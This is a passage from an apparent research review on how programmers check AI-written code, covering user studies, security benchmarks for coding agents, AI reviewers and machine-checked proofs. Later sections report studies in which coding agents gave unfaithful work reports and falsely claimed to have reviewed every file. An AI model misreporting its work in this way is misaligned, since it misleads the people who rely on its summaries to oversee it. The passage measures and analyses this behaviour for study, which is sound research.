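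In a study of the TiCoder system, fifteen programmers each worked on three short Python problems. For each problem they saw five suggestions, four with subtle faults and one correct, and had to say which, if any, was right. They could copy the code and run it. Each programmer did one problem without TiCoder. On another, they confirmed or rejected the results that the AI proposed for two tests, and on the third they supplied the test results themselves.

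| | Without TiCoder | Confirming results | Supplying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean time, seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Correctness was significantly higher for people who confirmed results (p = 0.001), but not for those who supplied them. The figures 0.84 and 0.64 can't be simple proportions of 15 people, so they are probably estimates adjusted by the statistical model. Workload fell significantly with both forms of TiCoder, but the differences in time and confidence weren't significant.

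Part of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to choose from. When people answered correctly, TiCoder removed one or two of the five suggestions, which raises the chance of guessing the right one from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The observed rise was much larger, so the tests evidently also helped people understand the task and examine the remaining code. Two of the people who failed on the underscore problem without TiCoder had written their own tests, but none of those tests exposed the fault.

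TiCoder can also make people reject good code. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone agreed when the AI proposed 0, but half of the people who had to supply the answer wrote 3, and TiCoder then discarded the correct program. People who supplied results made more mistakes, yet confidence was equally high in both TiCoder conditions.

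Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have confirmed a result of 3 if the AI had proposed it. On the underscore problem, though, both proposed results were wrong, and everyone asked to confirm them noticed. The researchers recommend letting people skip a test they're unsure about. They chose problems where the AI's tests were known to catch one or two of the faulty suggestions, so the experiment shows how good tests can help. An assistant that writes poor tests would help less.

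In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the programmer with a reference solution that never gives a wrong answer. After one question, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 82% of the problems in one collection, up from 67%. The researchers describe such figures as an upper limit for real users.

### Seeing values as the program runs

Live programming displays the values of a program's variables next to the code and updates them with every edit. Programmers can get the same information by adding print statements and rerunning the program, but many don't. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing these values automatically helps programmers judge AI-written code better.

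One of the study's problems was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, with ties going to the pair that comes first in the alphabet. In the string "tctcagag", the pairs "tc" and "ag" both occur twice, so the right answer is "ag". A program that keeps whichever tied pair it finds first returns "tc". That result looks plausible on its own, but a display of the counts shows the tie.

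Seventeen people took part, 8 with the live display and 9 with an ordinary "run" button. Both groups had ten minutes for each of two problems and saw the same five suggestions for each. None of the suggestions for the letter-pair problem was correct, while two of the five were correct for the other problem, which involved filling gaps in a table of data about dogs.

All six failures occurred among people without the display. Three submitted a letter-pair program that handled ties wrongly. One of them hadn't run the code, and another had trusted an incorrect comment in the AI's code that ties were resolved alphabetically. On the table problem, three people ran out of time before they could decide which suggestions were right.

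On each problem, three of the nine people without the display failed, compared with none of the eight with it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.21). One person failed both problems, so 5 of 9 people without the display failed at least once, compared with 0 of 8 with it. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 0.03 (own calculation). This calculation was chosen after the results were known and counts both accepting bad code and running out of time as failures, so it justifies little more than repeating the experiment with more people.

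The live display didn't make people more confident. On the letter-pair problem, when asked whether their program would work for other inputs, the median answer was "neutral" with the display and "agree" without it. The difference wasn't significant, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if the display had raised confidence without helping people find errors. Some people with the display knew about the tie but had run out of time to fix it.

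The display helped with the subtle fault in handling ties because the input that Ferdowsi and colleagues supplied happened to contain a tie. With a string that had a single most common pair, every value on the screen would have looked right. Similarly, someone who watches the /safedir function open an ordinary file will see nothing odd. The display makes each input more informative, but people still have to choose the input. People who had the display also spent less time reading the suggestions, and the difference was significant on the table problem (14% of the session against 30%). Less reading saves effort when the values reveal a fault, but could do harm when only reading the code would reveal it.

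*ShellVis* (2026) extends live programming to shell scripts, which are lists of system commands, and runs the scripts in a sandbox.

### Highlighting doubtful code

A language model writes code one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, so a tool can highlight the improbable tokens to flag possible errors. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens a programmer would most likely need to change.

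The probability a model assigns to a token can be a poor guide to whether the token is correct. A model may give the name of a new variable a low probability because many names would be correct. It can also give a wrong token a very high probability. In one of the study's programs, highlights based on low probability marked correct words such as "if" and "return" but missed the actual error, an extra "0" added to every answer.

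The researchers estimated which tokens needed changing by first having nine other programmers repair the same AI-written code. They then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six people assigned to each program had edited. These highlights came close to marking the answers in advance, so the results show roughly the best that highlighting could do.

Thirty employees of a technology company each repaired three programs, with ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had improbable tokens highlighted, and one had likely edits highlighted.

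| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Mean time, minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

People were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. They also passed the fewest tests with improbable tokens highlighted, which is the easiest kind of highlighting to produce, but the differences in tests passed weren't significant (p = 0.145).

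The tests used for these scores were also not hidden, and participants could run them as often as they liked. In the program with the extra "0", only that character was highlighted, and deleting it made the program pass every test. The repaired program would still fail on one edge case that the tests left out, so highlighting could have led people to a full score with a fault still undetected.

Many of the other errors were obvious, such as a keyword that doesn't exist in Python, and would have stopped the program anyway. This makes the experiment a weaker test of subtle faults than the TiCoder and live programming experiments. All three used problems about functional correctness, so their results don't show whether any of these aids helps people notice a vulnerability. Highlighting improbable tokens seems especially unsuited to finding vulnerabilities, because insecure patterns such as injectable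 SQL commands are common in existing code and a model may well assign them high probability.

### AI systems that review code

An AI critic reads a program and writes a review that points out its bugs. This is a more elaborate version of the follow-up security request that Mousavi and colleagues tried. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to write such reviews, on programs to which a person had added a bug. They compared its reviews with those by ordinary ChatGPT and human contractors.

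Both AI systems caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. The contractors knew Python but sometimes lacked knowledge of the program's subject, and the researchers don't present them as the best reviewers available. Current models are much stronger than the two systems tested, so AI's advantage over such reviewers has probably grown.

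Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones. This is weaker evidence, because a reader may prefer a long, fluent review even if it reports a problem that isn't there. A critic's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises such false alarms, particularly when most programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a critic that objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the correct ones will flag 8 faulty programs and 18 correct ones.

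| Invented figures | Critic objects | Critic doesn't object |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 8 | 2 |
| Correct programs | 18 | 72 |

Only 8 of the 26 objections (31%) are right. A programmer who rejects every program the critic objects to will catch 80% of the faults but also reject 18 good programs. One who investigates each objection can keep the good programs, but will search 18 times for faults that don't exist and may start to ignore the critic after the first few of those searches. Only 2 of the 74 programs without an objection (3%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all the programs, so programmers would be justified in feeling surer about those 74.

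A critic's detection rate also doesn't measure whether programmers act on its reviews. Many of the developers who were warned about MD5 did not act on the warning.

### More tests with AI help

AI can also write the tests while the programmer decides what to test and which results to believe. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects finding faults by repeating an experiment from 2012. Students had an hour to test a Java library of about 2,800 lines with defects planted in it. They had the library's documentation but not its source code. In the new round, 30 master's students used AI tools of their choice, mostly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The 48 people in the earlier group had worked by hand.

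The researchers ran every student's tests on 37 versions of the library, each with one seeded defect. A defect counted as found if at least one test failed on that version. They also ran the tests on a version with no seeded defects. A test that failed there counted as a false alarm unless it had exposed a defect the researchers didn't know about, which happened once.

| Average per person | With AI | By hand, 2012 |
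|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Defects found per 100 tests (own calculation) | 11 | 14 |
| False alarms per 100 tests (own calculation) | 8.6 | 10.0 |

Students with AI found about three quarters more defects (p = 0.013) than the 2012 group and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Their tests were about as trustworthy as the earlier group's, but there were more of them. Only 3 of 30 students with AI raised no false alarms, compared with 16 of 48 in the 2012 group. Outside an experiment, programmers have no clean version for comparison, so they have to work out whether each failing test has exposed a fault in the code or is itself wrong. If they decide wrongly, they may "repair" a function that was correct.

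The comparison isn't randomised, and more than a decade separates the groups. Students in the new round could withdraw their results, and three did. Those who had done badly had more reason to withdraw, and only one person with AI found no defects, compared with seven in 2012. To check whether withdrawals had skewed the comparison, Ramler and colleagues compared the ten best people in each group, who together found 31 different defects with AI and 24 without. The library also resembled Java's standard one, which is well covered in AI models' training data, so the benefit may be smaller for software that isn't.

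Even with AI, the average student found only about one defect in six, and the number of tests was sometimes a poor guide to what they covered. One student in the new round submitted 31 tests that all ran on similarly named parts of standard Java instead of the library, so they could not have found any of the seeded defects.

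## Whether the findings hold for coding agents

Most of the experiments with people used OpenAI's Codex models of 2022 or a version of Copilot running on GPT-4o. Coding agents of 2026 are far more capable, so the old percentages no longer apply. The general finding may still apply, because a better model doesn't change how people check code. Participants mostly checked that the code did what they wanted, and the flaws were in behaviour they hadn't thought to test. If agents still write working code that contains vulnerabilities, and programmers now read less of it, programmers will keep accepting flawed code.

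That is probably right as far as it goes, but it doesn't show whether people now accept more flawed code than before, or less. The answer depends on three quantities:

- f, the share of changes that are flawed
- m, the share of flawed changes that the reviewer accepts (the false acceptance rate)
- n, the number of changes the reviewer decides on per hour of review

accepted flaws per hour of review = n × f × m

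### When better code leads to more accepted flaws

If a programmer moves from an early assistant to an agent, flaws become rarer, but the programmer misses more of them and has much more code to review.

| Invented figures | Early assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed per hour (n) | 10 | 40 |
| Share flawed (f) | 40% | 10% |
| Share of flawed changes accepted (m) | 50% | 80% |
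| Flawed changes accepted per 100 reviewed | 20 | 8 |
| Flawed changes accepted per hour | 2 | 3.2 |

Each change is now much less likely to put a flaw into the software, but the programmer accepts 60% more flaws per hour. That total rises if the number of changes per hour, n, rises to more than 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times its earlier value. At 25 changes an hour the programmer would accept 2 flaws, as before, and at 15 only 1.2.

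The relevant row depends on what people do with the extra speed. A team that needs only 100 changes will have 8 flaws instead of 20, but a company that uses the agent to build four times as much software will have more flaws in total, even though each product is safer.

The miss rate can rise even if reviewers stay just as careful. Suppose that 30 of the early assistant's 40 flawed changes have flaws that are easy to spot and 10 have flaws that are hard to spot. If reviewers accept 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, they accept 12 + 8 = 20 of the 40, or half. If agents stop making the easily spotted mistakes, the same reviewers will accept 80% of the flawed changes that remain.

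### How often agents' code is flawed

Several benchmarks now score agents with hidden security tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests from real Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what the software should do and hardly reviewing the code.) A human programmer had once implemented each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The requests didn't mention security. The best agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote code that worked for 57% of the tasks but was also secure for only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

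Newer agents write working code far more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents passed the hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The most secure agent, running on Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on 25.1% of tasks. About 72% of the working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol were vulnerable (own calculation). The tasks differ from those used in 2025, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix, so the low security scores may not mean that agents have made little progress since then.

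One of the failures closely resembles the /safedir function. An agent running on Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. The agent wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they exposed. Its service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The service read the files with a function that also creates program objects if a file contains instructions to do so, which an attacker could exploit by uploading such a file. Two other agents used a safe version of the same function. Someone importing an ordinary archive would see no difference between the two versions.

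The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both functional and secure. For information exposure, the figure was under 1%. Wu, Ge and colleagues explain that a memory check is part of writing a function well, while deciding which data to withhold requires a policy that the task never stated. Some of these failures therefore resemble failures on the ambiguous hidden tests that Dong found. But users in ordinary work also leave such policies unstated, and an attacker can exploit the gap whoever is to blame.

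A reminder to write secure code helps more than it did with early assistants. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that were both functional and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, with hardly any loss of function. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one percentage point.

Neither benchmark can show that agents write less secure code than people. The original human code would have scored zero on security in every task, because the researchers chose tasks where it was vulnerable. Some agents also reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, so their security scores may be lower than they would be on new software.

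### Whole applications and Linux utilities

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined finished software. They searched GitHub for applications that Claude Code or Lovable had built almost entirely, with at least 90% of both the commits (saved sets of changes) and the lines of code marked as AI-written. They then randomly sampled 200 of the web applications that were publicly running. AI auditors reported 11,150 possible flaws, and 1,186 vulnerabilities remained after merging duplicates, automatic checks and human review. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability.

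The 91% figure is compatible with a low rate of flaws in each part of an application. If an application has 50 places where a vulnerability could arise, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Large human-written applications have many such places too, so that figure alone doesn't show that AI made these applications worse.

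Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, compared agents' work with human work. They used Claude Code to write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities, including the search tool grep, from the published manuals. Separate agents listed the required features, wrote tests, and planned, wrote and reviewed the program, while a person settled questions the manual left open. The researchers then fuzzed the agents' programs and the latest versions from the standard repositories with random inputs. The agents' programs failed less often, with fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as endless loops.

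| | What agents wrote | How researchers chose it | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | Parts of real projects | Hard cases where the existing code was vulnerable | A known kind of attack succeeded | About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions failed |
| Deng and colleagues | Whole web applications, with little human input | Random sample of public ones | Any confirmed vulnerability | 91% of applications failed |
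| Shafique and colleagues | Ten utilities, with close supervision | Well-known programs with detailed manuals | A crash or hang | Fewer failures than the human versions |

These results are compatible. Fuzzing mostly exposes memory errors and hangs, and agents handle memory safety best. Fuzzing would not reveal that a web application shows one customer's records to another. The utilities also had detailed manuals and an expert in charge, while many people who build applications with Lovable have neither.

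The security of an agent's code also depends on the code already in the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The average drop across five agents was 35 percentage points. The New York University students had seen a simple form of this when the assistant kept repeating a flaw already in their file. An agent's flaw rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the project.

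Comparisons from ordinary work are mixed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that a static analyser flagged vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits at about 3.8 times the rate in human-only ones. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written into the code in 0.9% of agents' proposed changes, compared with 2.2% of humans'. Neither study assigned tasks at random, so people may have given agents different work.

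Agents make some mistakes less often than people, and their programs can be more reliable, at least with good supervision. But they still often write working code with vulnerabilities when nobody mentions security, and the argument from the older experiments depends only on that.

### What people notice

The false acceptance rate is harder to update because measuring it requires an experiment with people. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have included a control group and had programmers use a current coding agent while researchers scored the security of their code against a hidden answer key. Bappy and colleagues' study of engineers using Gemini CLI lacked the control group.

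*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer on functional correctness. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent, running on the older model GPT-4.1, that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they wrote or adapted the code themselves. The researchers scored the websites against 15 rules taken from the task description, which the students had, though they never saw the rules as a list.

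Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the hidden rules. Judged by those rules alone, the agent would have looked like a clear improvement, but the students who used it then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a given function was for. When everyone had to add features using only the chatbot, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, but among agent users this knowledge didn't predict how many rules the first website met.

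Someone who doesn't know what a function is for will probably struggle to spot a flaw in it. Balepur and colleagues didn't measure how often people miss such flaws, but their result makes a higher miss rate plausible.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports a small judgement study with a withheld answer key. Ten developers judged two cases each, presented in three text formats, and 58 of their 60 decisions were adequate. Two cases are too few to estimate how often people miss flaws, and the developers received relevant code fragments instead of having to find them.

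### Reports of work that nobody did

People who don't read an agent's code often rely on its closing summary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such summaries from SWE-chat with logs of the agents' actions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the logs or went beyond them. Some of these claims may still have been true, since a fix can work even if the agent never checked it.

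In one case, a user's server failed because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code skipped any command that began with a comment, and every command did. Restarting the server was enough to expose this bug, but it would not reveal a vulnerability.

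Agents also make false reports when they review files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files, including a billing service and a payments service, and asked twelve models to review them. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

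Agents seem to claim success less often when their code fails outright, at least on small tasks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that in 13 of 684 steps an agent claimed completion although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, including two where none did. In 11 of the 13, the agent had followed a project instruction that the hidden tests didn't allow for, and its own tests passed.

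A summary can raise the false acceptance rate even if every statement in it is true. "All tests pass" was true of the archive importer, and a programmer who skips the review because of it will accept the vulnerability.

### AI reviewers could reverse the trend

Agents can also lower the miss rate by reviewing each other's code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs from real projects. Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64% figure is more useful here because those bugs had already got past human review. If such a reviewer also caught 64% of the flaws that the programmer in the invented example accepts, and the programmer acted on every warning, the total would fall from 3.2 to about 1.2 per hour, below the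 early assistant's 2.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that the best of eight agents, running on Grok 4.6, found 207 of 265 vulnerabilities (78%). No agent reported the same flaw in the repaired version of the code. But Grok's reviews of the repaired versions contained only 4% fewer findings than its reviews of the vulnerable ones, so a developer gets a list of about the same length whether or not the vulnerability is there. The older studies of warnings suggest that people may not pick out the entry that matters.

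Agents can often recognise their own mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 70% of cases. They evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it while writing the code. A programmer who always asks for a separate security review is therefore much better placed to catch vulnerabilities than one who only reads the agent's closing summary, and the older experiments provide little evidence about such a programmer.

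### How much code an hour of review covers

The evidence on volume comes mostly from programmers' own reports. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite one practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. If that person's review time stayed the same, the increase far exceeds the 2.5 times in the example. One account can't represent the profession, but it fits the surveyed agent users' view that line-by-line review can't keep up.

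A reviewer who gets four times as much code in the same hour has a quarter of the time for each change, and will probably miss more flaws unless better tools compensate. Nobody seems to have measured all three quantities for the same group of programmers, so we can't yet tell whether the total number of accepted flaws is rising or falling.

Ferris and Bonilla describe what can happen when a person relies on automatic checks instead of reading the code. The operator of a healthcare platform had no formal training in software engineering and used agents to write and review the code. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks passed and 10 never ran, it would show 100%. Several backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. The operator learned to recreate a failure deliberately and see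 whether the test caught it, which is a sensible way for someone who can't read the code to check a test.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, while a test covers only one. Some of the C code in the Stanford experiment failed for a single integer, and any attempt to prove that it worked for every integer would have failed at that one. Programmers write such proofs in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or read the proof.

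Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that these programs end normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

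This is much stronger than passing a hidden test suite, but only for the property in question. The faulty /safedir function shows the difference. Here are three statements that someone might try to prove about it:

- For every path, the function never reads or writes memory it shouldn't.
- For every path it opens, the path begins with "/safedir".
- For every path it opens, the file's real location is inside /safedir.

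The first two are true of the faulty function, so a proof checker would accept a proof of either. Only an attempt to prove the third would expose the two-dot trick. Even that proof would depend on a description of how the operating system finds files. If the description left out symbolic links, the function could still open a forbidden file through one.

The material people have to trust can be small compared with the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is 0.4% as much text, but still far more than most people could review in a day. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that choosing the specification and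 its assumptions is now the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the /safedir example supports their claim.

The experiment on AI-written assertions, which are very short specifications, showed that people can accept bad specifications as well as bad code. Specifications for whole applications also need the policies that agents rarely supplied in the benchmarks. A proof can establish that a clinic's software shows doctors' notes only to staff on a list, but someone at the clinic still has to decide whether receptionists belong on it.
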